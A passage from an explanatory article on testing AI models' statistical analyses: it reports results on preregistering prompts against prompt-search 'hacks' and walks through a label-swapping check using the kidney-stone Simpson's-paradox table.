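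The researchers looked back over 20 models to see how often a successful hack would have failed on the next model with usable output. It failed in 17 of 23 cases on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diets, or about 73% on each task. They then preregistered their own study. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the last model before the preregistration failed on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model released afterwards.

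For comparison, 44 of 184 usable results on the diet task (24%) reached the threshold across all configurations. After a successful hack, the same configuration succeeded again in 12 of 44 cases (27%). Success on one model therefore barely helped predict success on the next, as the proposal assumes. The protocol removes the advantage of searching for a good prompt, but an untuned configuration would still have produced a false effect about a quarter of the time.

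On the reviews, 23 of 197 usable results (12%) reached the threshold, and hacks succeeded again in 6 of 23 cases (26%). Searching would still have given a researcher some advantage there. The diet threshold was also low. Ordinary statistical significance with 100 pairs requires 59%, and only two of the 184 results reached that level.

The delay is modest. A researcher who preregistered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for a new model. When Thomas and colleagues added real effects to the diet data, measurements with the next model confirmed them about as often as repeat measurements with the same model.

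When an agent analyses a data file, this protocol could stop a scientist from rewording the request until they get the result they want. But the new agent could still search through specifications on its own. And if the preregistered plan is to pool the kidney-stone patients, every future model that follows it will make the same mistake.

### A worked check with the kidney-stone table

The surgeon can also test whether a model's verdict depends on the data and the circumstances of the study. This is difficult with the kidney-stone table because the model may have seen it, or others like it, in training. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish between training data that contain the exact test item and training data that contain many similar ones. In the first case, the model may have memorized that the answer is A. In the second, it may have learned from many examples of Simpson's paradox to choose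 the treatment with the worse overall rate.

Four versions of the table can distinguish these possibilities. The first is the original, whose rows divide patients by stone size. The second swaps the treatments' columns. The third keeps the group sizes but swaps the treatments' success rates within each stone size, rounded to whole patients. The fourth keeps the original counts but describes the randomized trial, in which the rows show whether patients bled heavily, so pooling them is correct.

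| Version | First row, A and B | Second row, A and B | All patients, A and B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 of 87, 234 of 270 | 192 of 263, 55 of 80 | 78%, 83% | A |
| Columns swapped | 234 of 270, 81 of 87 | 55 of 80, 192 of 263 | 83%, 78% | B |
| Rates swapped | 75 of 87, 251 of 270 | 181 of 263, 58 of 80 | 73%, 88% | B |
| Bleeding | 81 of 87, 234 of 270 | 192 of 263, 55 of 80 | 78%, 83% | B |

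The surgeon has to work out the last column by hand before asking the model. For the first three versions, this means adjusting for stone size, which gives rates of 83% for A and 78% for B in the original table and the reverse in the other two. In the fourth version, the pooled rates favour B.

The surgeon should then run every version with the familiar treatment names and again with neutral ones, such as "Method K" and "Method M". Varying which name goes with which treatment, and which column comes first, prevents a preference for one name or position from looking like a preference for a treatment. A model might still recognize "81 of 87", so changing the counts by one or two patients also helps, as long as the better treatment stays the same.

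The surgeon should ask in each question which treatment the data favour, because none of the adjusted differences is statistically significant. If the model's answer is that the data are inconclusive, the surgeon should count it separately, not as a mistake.

After converting the names back to A and B, the surgeon can compare the usual answers with these patterns:

| Original | Columns swapped | Rates swapped | Bleeding | What the pattern suggests |
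|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | B | The model uses the counts and takes into account what the rows mean |
| A | B | B | A | It always compares within rows, even when it should pool |
| B | A | B | B | It always pools |
| A | A | A | A | It repeats the textbook verdict |
| A | B | A | A | It expects a paradox and picks the treatment with the worse overall rate |

Four of these five patterns give A on the original table, so that table alone can't distinguish them. The patterns also don't prove how the model reached its answers, since another strategy could produce the same answers. But only the first pattern is correct on all four versions, so any other stable pattern is a good reason not to rely on the model for this kind of comparison.

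The surgeon should also run each version repeatedly. A model guessing at random between A and B would be right in at least 15 of 20 runs only about 2% of the time. If the model is right in 17 of 20 runs, its exact success rate is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 95%.

The answers may also be mixed. Suppose that, with familiar names, the model chooses A in all 20 runs on the original table but chooses B in only 11 of 20 when the columns are swapped. With neutral names, it chooses B in 19 of 20 runs on the swapped table. The model can evidently do the comparison, but familiar names make it less likely to follow the table. As in Zhang and Li's test with hidden gene names, the model could be recalling what it learned in training or reasonably doubting the data. The surgeon should therefore check whether the model mentioned a conflict with published results in any of the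 nine runs where it chose A.

A model that gets every version right may still give no warning when stone size is missing. The surgeon can test this by deleting the two rows and leaving only the totals. A good answer would report that B has the higher overall rate and warn that the two groups of patients may have differed before treatment.

Testing four versions with two sets of names, 20 times each, takes 160 runs, which costs little for a small table. Koch and colleagues reported a cost of $43 per attempt for whole studies in computational biology. At that price, 160 runs would cost almost $7,000, so a scientist with a large data set would have to use fewer versions or runs.

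Swapping the treatment labels in the file is still a useful check for unpublished data, where the right answer is unknown. If the agent repeats the same analysis, the estimated difference between the treatments should keep its size and change sign. If it doesn't, the scientist should find out whether the agent changed its method or ignored the labels. Passing this check shows that the estimate follows the data, but the analysis may be wrong anyway. For example, an agent that pools the kidney-stone patients would pass, because its 5-point advantage for B would become a 5-point advantage for A.
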